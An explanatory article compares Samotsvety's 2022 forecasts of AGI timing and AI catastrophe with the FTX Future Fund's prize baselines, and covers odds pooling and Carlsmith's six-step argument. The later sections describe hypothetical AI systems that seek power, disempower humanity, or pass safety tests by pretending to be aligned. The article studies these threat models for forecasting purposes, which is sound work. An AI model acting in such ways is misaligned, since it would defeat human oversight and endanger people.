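# Samotsvety's 2022 AI risk forecasts and the FTX Future Fund's baseline probabilities

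## The forecasters, the funder and the questions

Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose members estimate probabilities on questions of public importance and pool the results. On 9 September 2022 it published the pooled answers of eleven members to five questions about when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Three of the questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two weeks later the foundation's grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, announced its own probabilities on nearly the same three questions, all lower than Samotsvety's, and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change them.

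Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland were the main founders of Samotsvety, which began as a team on the forecasting platform INFER, then called Foretell. They later invited people with strong forecasting records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open. A few members are also superforecasters, people whom the company Good Judgment has identified as exceptionally accurate on questions that usually resolve within about a year. Other members joined through social connections, and Lifland, who wrote up Samotsvety's AI forecasts, conceded that this tilted the group somewhat towards effective altruism. The group also forecasts subjects other than AI, and the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* page lists two rounds of forecasts on nuclear risk and one on an American court case.

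Most of the people involved came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that Gizmodo (2022) described as research and philanthropy that apply scientific method and reasoning to charitable giving. Many of its members are longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was for a time the movement's most prominent donor. According to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, the Future Fund started in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher by training, led it.

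### From a book review to a prize

The forecasts grew out of a book review. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, made the case for longtermism to a general audience. In an endnote, he put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century, in which AI systems with unintended goals permanently take power from humanity, at about 3%. Lifland (2022) argued that this was too low in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, published on 1 September 2022. He mentioned in passing that he had expected "tons of skepticism" when Samotsvety discussed a long report on the subject, but almost every forecaster put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more.

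The next day another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, asked in the comments whether the group could share its numbers. Lifland replied within half an hour that the group had not recorded them very well, and that they ran to 2070 while the review dealt with 2100. He said he would try to collect new ones. The FTX Foundation had separately asked for forecasts on three questions about AI, so Lifland surveyed the members on all five questions together, two for Wildeford and three for the foundation. He published the results on 9 September.

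Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) published the Future Fund's numbers on 23 September in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, calling them their current positions. MacAskill, whose estimate had prompted the exchange, was a co-author. Samotsvety's post came before the announcement, so it could not have been a rebuttal of the fund's baselines, which were still unpublished. The announcement did not mention Samotsvety's survey, and neither text shows whether Beckstead knew the forecasters' answers when he settled on his own. The post was also ineligible for the prize, which was open only to original work published after the announcement.

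### The rules of the prize

The fund gave two reasons for the competition. It wanted outside scrutiny of the assumptions that guided its spending, since a mistake about AI in either direction would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". It also wanted to test whether large prizes work as philanthropy, and in particular the suspicion that experts who find speculation about AI silly could easily refute it if they were paid to.

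The fund tied its main awards to three propositions. For each one, it published a baseline probability and the values to which an entrant would have to shift it to win.

| Proposition | Baseline | Moved to, for $500,000 | Moved beyond, for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | 3% or 75% |
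| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) | none |

The fund did not explain why the last row has no upper threshold. Presumably a funder that already ranked AI among its top priorities would change little if it learned that AGI by 2100 was nearly certain.

The amount of persuasion these steps required is easier to see in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.25. Going from 15% to 35% raises the odds from about 0.18 to 0.54, a threefold increase. By Bayes' rule, an entrant would have needed evidence three times as likely to turn up if catastrophe followed AGI as if it did not. Going from 15% to 7% divides the odds by a little over two, and going from 15% to 75% multiplies them by seventeen. The $500,000 awards therefore required a strong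 argument, while the $1.5 million awards required something close to a complete change of view.

The fund also offered smaller prizes. A new canonical reference on one of the questions, or a canonical critique of the fund's position, could earn $200,000 without changing any of the fund's probabilities. The three entries that most informed the fund would get at least $50,000 each, and the next three to ten would get $15,000 each. Entries were open until 23 December.

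Beckstead and colleagues kept the final decision for themselves, but recognized that entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to having wasted it. As a check, they planned to have Good Judgment choose a panel of superforecasters, who would independently read a selection of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly passed over a contender for one of the largest awards, the fund would pay that entrant $200,000 or more. In the announcement, they acknowledged that superforecasters have shown their skill only on shorter-term events, and described them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

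Sempere, of Samotsvety, objected to the thresholds. He pointed out in the comments that, under the published rules, two entries that together moved the fund across a threshold might both go unpaid, or only the second might be paid. He added that an author who knew of evidence on both sides had a reason to present only one. Sempere would have paid for every shift in proportion to its size. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth much less to a funder than their size suggests. Suppose a funder thinks early and late AGI are equally likely and splits its money evenly between preparing for each, with diminishing returns on both. If its belief moves by one percentage point, it reallocates about 1% of its budget, and that money does only slightly more good than before. If its belief moves ten times as far, it reallocates ten times as much money and the gain per dollar is also about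 ten times as large, so the shift is worth roughly a hundred times as much. This is a fair defence of paying more for big changes, but it doesn't address Sempere's complaint about one-sided entries.

Michael Dickens pointed out a different gap. The fund had said that it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of the AI problem altogether, but an entrant who proved this would not change any of the three probabilities. Beckstead replied that the fund had preferred to start with something it could communicate and judge cleanly.

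The Future Fund wrote of "our" position, but the baselines were Beckstead's subjective probabilities, according to a footnote. He gave them "for the sake of definiteness", and they did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its funders. Comparing Samotsvety with the Future Fund therefore strictly means comparing a pool of eleven people with one person who directed a great deal of money.

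### What the terms meant

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, which people define in many ways. Beckstead and colleagues defined it by comparison with a hypothetical world where, for any human who can do any job, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less, and where whole companies run on AI managers and AI workers. By their definition, AGI has arrived once AI systems power a transformation as profound as the one that world would go through. AI need not take over every job to meet this test, and systems that only automated scientific research would probably qualify. AI that caused human extinction would count automatically, even if economic output had never risen. Otherwise, the first proposition, which concerns only worlds where AGI has been developed, would have excluded a system that killed everyone before it transformed the economy.

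The FTX Foundation had given the forecasters essentially the same definition, and Lifland quoted its central phrase on 9 September. Replying to a comment, Beckstead confirmed that his dates for AGI were unconditional, meaning they allowed for wars, regulation or deliberate restraint that might slow the technology down.

The questions that Samotsvety answered for Wildeford use two further terms. Transformative AI, or TAI, goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. APS-AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the report that the group had discussed. The letters stand for advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. APS systems outperform the best humans at some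 tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They pursue objectives by making and carrying out plans based on models of the world, and those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. TAI and AGI in the prize's sense are defined by AI's effects on the world, whereas APS-AI is defined by what the systems can do, so APS systems could in principle exist for some time before either of the other thresholds was met.

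Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but people could survive such a catastrophe. In October 2022 Lifland asked Beckstead whether two examples would count under the prize's definition. In the first, AGI locks humanity into a future that looks wonderful by present standards but has at most 1% of the value it might have had. Beckstead said that this counted. In the second, the AGI faithfully serves somebody's values, but those values give no weight to animal suffering, and the future turns out worthless or worse. Beckstead said that this did not count, though it "would be a really big deal".

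The second answer depends on the phrase "loss of control" in the prize's first proposition. That phrase restricted the range of disasters Beckstead's 15% covered, while Samotsvety's question included any existential catastrophe that AI caused.

### Betting on the end of the world

These numbers are all subjective probabilities, not frequencies, and Beckstead and colleagues said theirs did not come from detailed, well-confirmed models. They explained subjective probabilities as fair betting odds, at which a person would be roughly indifferent between betting for a proposition and betting against it. For example, someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2043 at 20% should be as willing to buy as to sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then.

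A commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that this breaks down for the proposition that mattered most. A ticket that pays out if AGI kills everyone is worth nothing to its holder, however probable extinction may be, because nobody would be alive to collect. Its price would therefore not reflect the buyer's beliefs. Having one party hand over the money now and get it back later if the world survives would not be enough to fix this, since advanced AI might radically change the value of money in the meantime. That change in value would also affect a bet on AGI by 2043. He suggested imagining a bettor outside this world who has no influence on it except through the payout. Beckstead replied that the intention was "roughly something like this".

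Real bets make forecasters more careful because careless ones lose money. Imagining an observer outside the world preserves the meaning of the number, but that observer has nothing to lose. No one could use an actual wager to hold Beckstead or the eleven forecasters to account for the odds of catastrophe they reported.

### The end of the prize

The competition lasted seven weeks. FTX collapsed in early November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that many grants already promised would probably go unpaid, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded the grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy,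 and Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, added a note at the top of the prize announcement. He wrote that anyone was very unlikely to receive the prize money and advised entrants to save their work for a contest that another funder was planning.

That funder was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in the same movement, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) opened the replacement on 10 March 2023 and called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's contest. The new contest kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe given AGI by 2070, but dropped the one about 2100. It also redefined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Six winners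 were to share $225,000, less than a sixth of what the Future Fund had offered for a single entry that greatly changed its views. The contest accepted work first posted after 23 September 2022, so that people who had begun entries for the old prize could still use them. Samotsvety's forecasts had missed the first contest's cutoff by two weeks and were also too old for the second.

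## The survey: numbers, pooling and comparison with the baselines

Eleven members of the group answered Lifland's survey. He thanked ten people for their forecasts, so he was presumably the eleventh. Most of them had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and they had discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings, so their answers were less independent than those of eleven strangers would be. To address suspicions of in-group bias, Lifland also pooled the answers of the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined the group. Most of the five had barely encountered the movement by then, though several became more involved afterwards.

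The table sets the results that Samotsvety published beside Beckstead's baselines. The range runs from the lowest individual answer to the highest.

| Question | All 11 | The five | Range | Future Fund baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% | 15% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% | 20% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% | 60% |
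| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% | none |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% | none |

The forecasters' estimates differed from one another far more than their pooled estimate differed from Beckstead's. On the first question, the most optimistic forecaster gave odds of 1 to 24 and the most pessimistic gave odds of 49 to 1, more than a thousandfold difference. Lifland told a commenter that such ranges were common on questions this hard, and that a narrow range might have made him worry about herding. He added that in a few cases there were one or two outliers at each end and the rest were relatively close together.

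### How the pooling works

For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest forecast and took the geometric mean of the odds of the others. This means converting each remaining probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the *n* odds together and taking the *n*th root. The result, *O*, converts back to a probability as *O*/(1 + *O*).

Here is an invented example with five forecasters.

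| Forecast | 4% | 15% | 35% | 60% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.042 | 0.176 | 0.538 | 1.5 | 49 |

Dropping the 4% and 98% forecasts leaves three sets of odds, whose product is about 0.143. The cube root gives pooled odds of 0.52, or a probability of 34%. Pooling all five forecasts gives 44%, and their plain average is 42%.

Trimming limits the effect of extreme forecasts, which can be large because odds have no upper limit. If the most worried of these imaginary forecasters had said 99.9% instead of 98%, their odds would have gone from 49 to 999. The plain average would hardly have changed and the trimmed pool would have stayed at 34%, but the untrimmed pool would have risen from 44% to 59%.

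Samotsvety had encountered this in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, when five of its members and three outside forecasters estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. They got 24 in a million with the most extreme forecasts removed and 3.1 in a million with them included. The group used the higher figure, citing "the extremity of outliers" (Samotsvety, 2022).

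The trimming mattered much less on the AI questions. The published ranges reveal the two forecasts that Lifland dropped each time. Putting them back raises the chance of catastrophe given AGI from 38% to about 42%, the chance of takeover from 25% to 27% and the chance of transformative AI from 81% to 84%. The chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 73% to 72%, and the chance of AGI within 20 years stays at 32%. The trimming therefore made Samotsvety look slightly less worried than it was, so it can't explain why the group's estimates were higher than Beckstead's.

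Readers cannot repeat this check for the subgroup of five, because Lifland did not publish their range. The subgroup's 23% pools only three forecasts, because two of the five were dropped.

### Why use odds at all?

Averaging the probabilities would have been simpler, but the geometric mean of odds has the advantage of fitting well with Bayes' rule. When everyone in a group sees the same new evidence and agrees on its strength, each person's odds are multiplied by the same factor, and so is the geometric mean. The group therefore gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating. A plain average of probabilities lacks this property, and it barely changes when a small probability is replaced by a minute one. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with one in a trillion.

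*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues against taking the geometric mean of odds, which is the same as averaging log odds. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and that each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Pooling the odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event a third, so the total is 100%. The essay's other main objection is that a single unreliable source can shift pooled odds by any amount, but can shift an average of probabilities only by a limited amount.

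Lifland's trimming largely answers the second complaint, at least when there is only one outlier at either end. On the first, a commenter called SimonM replied that the question was empirical, and that both the median and the average of log odds far outperformed the average of probabilities in the cases he cared about. Another commenter built a simulation in which all the experts watch the same evidence unfold but each stops at a random moment. The more extreme forecasts then tend to come from the experts who have seen the most evidence, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more weight does better.

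So the method is reasonable for a single yes-or-no question, which is how Lifland used it. The failure to add up matters only when someone combines the pooled answers to several questions.

### The size of the gaps

Beckstead's 15% corresponds to odds of 0.18, and Samotsvety's 38% to odds of 0.61, about 3.5 times as high. The two were much closer on timing, where Samotsvety's odds were 1.9 times the baseline for AGI within 20 years and 1.8 times for AGI by 2100. Of the group's three answers, only the 38% exceeds the fund's upper prize threshold for its question, which was 35%. The group's 32% for AGI within 20 years is well below the 45% threshold for that question.

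The five forecasters from outside effective altruism were closer than the whole group to Beckstead's probability of catastrophe. Their 23% is 1.7 times the baseline in odds and does not reach the threshold. On both questions about danger, their odds were roughly half those of the whole group. Yet they were slightly more confident than the whole group that AGI and transformative AI would arrive this century, and only somewhat more doubtful about the next 20 years. They differed from their colleagues mainly in how dangerous they thought the technology would be. Because the pool of eleven includes the five, the contrast with the other six is presumably sharper than the table shows.

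This may mean that involvement in effective altruism inflates people's estimates of AI risk. Alternatively, people who already found the arguments about AI convincing may have been more likely to join the movement. The survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and with only three forecasts left after trimming, one person changing their mind could shift the subgroup's figure a good deal.

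### Did the two sides answer the same questions?

Samotsvety's 20-year AGI forecast runs to September 2042, less than four months before the Future Fund's date of 1 January 2043. Samotsvety and the fund used essentially the same definition of AGI, and both gave unconditional probabilities.

The catastrophe questions match less well, because Samotsvety's covered any existential catastrophe from AI, while the fund's covered only loss of control. Beckstead and colleagues had listed concentration of power as a separate problem, in which people with an edge in AI misuse it and do lasting damage to humanity's future. A permanent dictatorship set up with obedient AI would therefore count toward Samotsvety's 38% but not Beckstead's 15%. The same applies to an AGI that faithfully serves somebody whose values ruin the future, a case Beckstead told Lifland he would not count.

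Lifland wrote that catastrophes other than misaligned takeover were "a non-negligible consideration" for him, and he guessed that the same was true of several others, though he gave most of the weight to takeover. If the rest of the group agreed with him, more than half of the 38% was about loss of control. That would be at least 19%, still a little above Beckstead's figure, so this could explain much of the gap but not all of it. Samotsvety's forecast passed the prize threshold only if the forecasters gave misuse and other such disasters almost no weight. If even a twelfth of the 38% came from those disasters, the part that answers the fund's question falls to about 35% or below.

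### From 38% to an overall risk

Samotsvety's two risk figures, 25% and 38%, measure different things. The 25% is the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe comes before APS-AI. It includes the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives this century. The 38% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and it covers other kinds of AI catastrophe besides takeover. If, purely for illustration, AGI has a 55% chance of arriving by 2070, then 38% of 55% is 21%, and a few more points of risk from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 would bring the total to about 25%.

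A similar difference in conditions probably explains part of the gap between 81% for transformative AI and 73% for AGI by 2100, since only the 81% assumes that no other catastrophe happens first. If the two terms meant exactly the same thing, the figures would imply about a one in ten chance that another catastrophe prevents AGI by 2100. They differ somewhat, so this is only a rough estimate.

Each side's overall risk can be calculated by multiplying its chance of AGI by 2070 by its chance of catastrophe if AGI comes by then. Neither side published the first number, but it must lie between their chances of AGI by the early 2040s and by 2100. For Samotsvety, that gives a joint risk between 12% (38% of 32%) and 28% (38% of 73%). For the Future Fund, it gives between 3% and 9%. Beckstead narrowed the Future Fund's range by explaining that he spread his probability of AGI over the century so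 that a year at the start had about twice the weight of a year at the end. That implies roughly a 42% chance of AGI by 2070 and a joint risk of about 6%.

Samotsvety's lowest possible figure is higher than the fund's highest, so the two differ under any assumption about AGI by 2070. The five give figures between 6% and 18%, which overlap with the fund's range.

These products leave out catastrophes from AGI developed after 2070, and the difference between "any catastrophe" and "loss of control" affects them too. They also combine answers that Lifland pooled separately. He dropped two forecasts from each question, and these may not have come from the same two people each time. If he had dropped none, multiplying each person's two answers first and then pooling the products by the same method would have given the same risk or a lower one, so the group's joint figures may be somewhat too high.

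### The repeat survey of January 2023

Four months later Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked Samotsvety for new forecasts to include in a literature review. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023. This time they forecast only when AGI would arrive, using a different definition adapted from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, counted AGI as having arrived once someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test. In this test, judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, while human participants try to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the participants. The participants must be better at answering knowledge questions than 95% of the population, and they can consult experts.

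A commenter, aogara, found this an odd thing to forecast. An AI might transform the economy or become capable of taking over the world long before it could fool the judges. It could also pass the test but change little because of regulation or high running costs, or pose no great danger because it had no goals of its own. Aogara would have preferred forecasts of economic growth, of existential risk directly, or of the first year in which world energy use exceeds that of every earlier year by 30%. Yagudin agreed that the definition was imperfect but said the group had told its forecasters to read it "in spirit" to avoid such edge cases. Aogara accepted this but thought that the shared idea of AGI itself breaks down in important ways, since economic impact and existential risk might arrive at quite different times. The instruction makes the forecasts less sensitive to the quirks of the test,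 but it also makes it harder to say exactly what the forecasters were predicting.

The group published eight individual forecasts, which it had not done in 2022. Epoch AI then fitted a smooth curve to each and pooled the curves using the geometric mean of odds, so its figures differ a little from the group's own.

| | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 20% | 40% | 31% | 28% |
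| AGI by 2050 | 44% | 75% | 63% | 60% |
| AGI by 2100 | 67% | 93% | 81% | 89% |
| Year by which AGI is 10% likely | 2025 | 2028 | 2026 | 2024 |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2034 | 2060 | 2041 | 2043 |

The pooling method makes almost no difference here. The geometric mean of odds for the eight answers gives 30%, 63% and 82%, within about a point of the plain means. Fitting curves changes the results more. Epoch AI's version reaches 10% in 2024, a year before any of the eight forecasters did. It also reaches 90% in 2104, although two of the forecasters put the chance of AGI ever arriving at only 80% to 90%, because some other catastrophe might come first. The fitted curves eventually climb towards 100%, so they cannot represent that opinion. The group's own figures are the better guide to what its members believed.

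*Future Matters* #7, from van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter, summed up the change in those members' forecasts as a shortening from about 32% by 2042 to 50% by 2041. (Stafforini had contributed to both of Samotsvety's surveys.) The mean of 2041 somewhat understates the change, since two forecasters with late dates raise it. The other six all reached 50% by 2039. The chance of AGI by 2100 rose less, from 73% to 81%. Nearly the same people took part both times, so a change of membership is unlikely to account for much of the shift. The new definition may account for some of it, but one can't say in which direction, since a system could pass the test either before or after it transformed the world.

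Samotsvety gave several reasons for its shorter timelines. The forecasters had spent more time on the arguments, including the worry that they had mostly been exposed to one side. They had used the latest AI systems extensively and watched other people build new applications on them, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. They had also changed their method. Some still gave substantial weight to sceptical estimates based on how long researchers had been trying to build AGI without success, but the group as a whole now relied more on imagining progress year by year and asking what might interrupt it, such as a general slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI interpreted this change as a large factor in the shorter timelines.

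## The reasoning behind the two sets of numbers

Samotsvety (2022) gave no reasons for its forecasts. Lifland said that the members were short of time and that he might publish their reasoning later. In the meantime he referred readers to his review of MacAskill's book, where he had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at 35% and the chance of transformative AI at 80%. His figure for transformative AI is almost the same as the pooled one, but his figure for takeover is ten points higher, so at least some of his colleagues must have rejected part of his case, and his arguments can't be taken as theirs.

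The members did have Carlsmith's report in common. His original estimate was about 5%. Almost all the members gave at least that much, and many gave 10% or more.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith argues that capable AI systems that plan strategically would tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. He contrasts these systems, which would work against anyone who tried to stop them, with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

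1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas.
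5. **Disempowerment:** this goes far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently.
6. **Catastrophe:** the loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the overall risk. Lifland made his own estimates of these probabilities twice, for 2070 in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and for 2100 in his review of MacAskill's book.

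| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 35% |

The two estimates for 2070 differ almost sixfold, although Carlsmith and Lifland agree exactly on timelines and how bad disempowerment would be. Most of the difference comes from their values for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Using Lifland's values for those two steps in Carlsmith's calculation raises the result from 5% to 19%.

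### Where Lifland and Carlsmith disagree

Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives is that collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work without planning strategically as a whole. Lifland replies that more general and more agent-like systems have worked better so far, and he expects their advantage to grow. He also liked a comparison by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who had reviewed the report. Kokotajlo imagined someone in 1960 refusing to be more than 90% confident that computers would have military uses, on the grounds that the future is hard to predict.

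In judging how difficult alignment is, Carlsmith counts a system as safe if it would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets, even if it is not perfectly aligned. He expects full alignment to be very hard, since machine learning selects systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and developers neither directly control nor understand the objectives that result. Safety in practice might be much easier. Developers can train against power-seeking, restrict what a system can do and test it before release, and the threat of regulation or liability gives them a reason to be careful. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that people will be looking for.

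Lifland is much more pessimistic. He compares controlling a far more capable agent to a child having to hire an adult to run their company, and he sees little promise in existing alignment techniques. His biggest hope is that AI systems without the dangerous combination of abilities will help with alignment research. Another reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also persuaded him that developers under pressure will talk themselves into releasing a dangerous system, so it may not need to look very safe.

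Carlsmith and Lifland both expect trouble if misaligned systems are deployed, but Carlsmith thinks smaller accidents will probably come first and give people a chance to respond. Lifland thinks that if one developer releases a misaligned system, others probably will too, because they all face the same technical problem. He also expects the systems to keep getting smarter, so high-impact failures feel "inevitable" to him once misaligned systems are released.

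Carlsmith and Lifland differ most about what would follow a trillion dollars of damage from AI. Carlsmith sees a very big gap between that much damage and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, especially if AI improves gradually. Lifland, agreeing with Soares, thinks few systems would be capable of the first but not the second. If capabilities increase slowly, the world could have years to learn from systems that do serious but recoverable damage, but if they increase quickly, AI might pass that stage before governments react. Lifland still sees some hope in a huge warning that alerts people to the danger, or in killing everyone turning out to be "really really hard".

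Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought very much about his 95% for the last step. Lifland gives the same figure because he thinks most of the goals an AI could have would, if fully pursued, produce a future with almost no value by human standards.

### How firm are the estimates?

Carlsmith's answer varied between about 1% and 40% when he tried low and high values for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%, without saying which steps he had changed. Lifland said he might end up anywhere between 10% and 90% on further reflection. He found the reviews by Soares, who put the risk by 2070 at over 77%, and Kokotajlo, who put it at 65%, the most compelling, but many other people he respected gave estimates below 35%.

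Lifland also gave some weight to what his fellow forecasters had said about Carlsmith's report, though he thought generalists deserved less weight than people with good judgement who had studied AI risk for years. His estimate and the group's are not independent evidence, because he had learned from their opinions and his own forecast presumably went into their pool.

He also argued, in his review of the report, that asking about each step towards disaster makes people think about one system or group of systems, when safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys a system that disempowers humanity. With many developers, very high probabilities may be right for several steps, but people hesitate to give them because they sound overconfident. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a stable, safe state, much as a board-game player thinks about positions from which they can expect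 to win. Carlsmith replied that this question was too broad because it brings in misuse of AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI, but he agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on the need to stop every developer from deploying a dangerous system.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He noted that adding steps can lower an estimate, and that the product of his probabilities is strictly a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his claims were false. He added perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He also rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%, but this was a weak test because he was already used to that answer.

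### Why 80% for transformative AI?

Lifland's case for transformative AI this century starts from a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train such a system. In one of its scenarios, they need enough to replicate natural selection, or as much computation as all the animals in history performed. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 is still about 50% in that scenario, and Lifland used this as a soft lower bound. The scenario is conservative about how much computation developers need, but when they can afford it still depends on how quickly hardware improves and how much they spend.

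Lifland had several reasons for going higher. He already saw training AI on many kinds of tasks with human feedback as a somewhat plausible route to transformative AI. He gave transformative AI only a 10–15% chance of arriving within ten years, but eighty years is a long time to refine the technique. AI was also beginning to speed up AI research, for instance by helping to design chips and making Google's programmers slightly more productive. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers put the chance of APS systems by 2070 above 50%, including some who doubted that the risk was large. Lifland settled on 80% but could imagine settling anywhere from 60% to 90%.

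### Beckstead's reasons

Beckstead relied on much of the same material. He found Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable" but thought the final estimate was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably change his mind if someone persuaded him that the probability of one of the steps should be much higher or lower. Carlsmith thanks him in the report's acknowledgements for guidance and support throughout the project.

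Beckstead's 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so a fair comparison has to leave the timelines step out of the other estimates. Without it, Carlsmith's original 5% becomes 8% and Lifland's 30% becomes 46%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he kept his 65% for timelines, his revised figure becomes a little over 15%, almost the same as Beckstead's. The comparison is approximate because APS systems are not quite the same as AGI and Carlsmith counted only catastrophes that happen by 2070.

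Beckstead published no values for the individual steps, so his exact disagreement with the forecasters is unknown. But disagreeing about a single step could put two readers of the same report about as far apart as Beckstead and the forecasters. Replacing Carlsmith's value for alignment difficulty with Lifland's raises Carlsmith's estimate from 8% to 15%. Using Lifland's value for disempowerment as well raises it to 30%, most of the way to Samotsvety's 38%.

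Beckstead blended several simple models to estimate timing. He had long believed that computers would eventually be able to do what brains do. He started from a prior, a probability set before looking at the details of the technology. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, had developed such a prior. It treats AGI as a goal researchers have pursued for some time without success, and gives an 8% chance of reaching it by 2036. Beckstead then assigned substantial probability to hardware and algorithms continuing to improve over the coming decades.

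Beckstead was extremely unsure how much computation AGI would need. His range was from the amount a human brain uses to a few orders of magnitude less than evolution used, and he gave each tenfold increase within it the same probability. If available computation grows by a constant percentage every year, it covers an equal part of that range each year, so AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year. He expected growth to slow down, and thought continued failure would suggest the problem was harder than it looked, so his distribution was roughly trapezoidal, sloping down to 2100 with a long tail after that. A straight line that falls from about 1% a year in 2022 to half that in 2100 gives 60% by the end of the century and just under 20% by 2043, so his published probabilities for those two dates are consistent.

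That left a 40% chance of no AGI by 2100, for which Beckstead's possible reasons included technological stagnation, insufficient data or hardware, and difficulties he hadn't thought of. Stagnation is one of the few subjects with group figures. Five Samotsvety forecasters, including Lifland, had put the chance of economic stagnation this century at 5%, with answers from 1% to 10%. Beckstead gave no number for it, but his AGI forecast may have been lower partly because he thought stagnation more likely. He was impressed by recent progress in deep learning and wouldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument he had seen for such short timelines moved him far from his other models.

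### Spreading uncertainty over the steps

Alex Bates entered the Future Fund's prize with *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which argued that everyone had been using Carlsmith's steps incorrectly and put the risk from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates, a health economist who posted on the EA Forum as Froolow, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking them to assume that someone invents AGI and give a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, and asking directly for the overall risk gave 23.2%.

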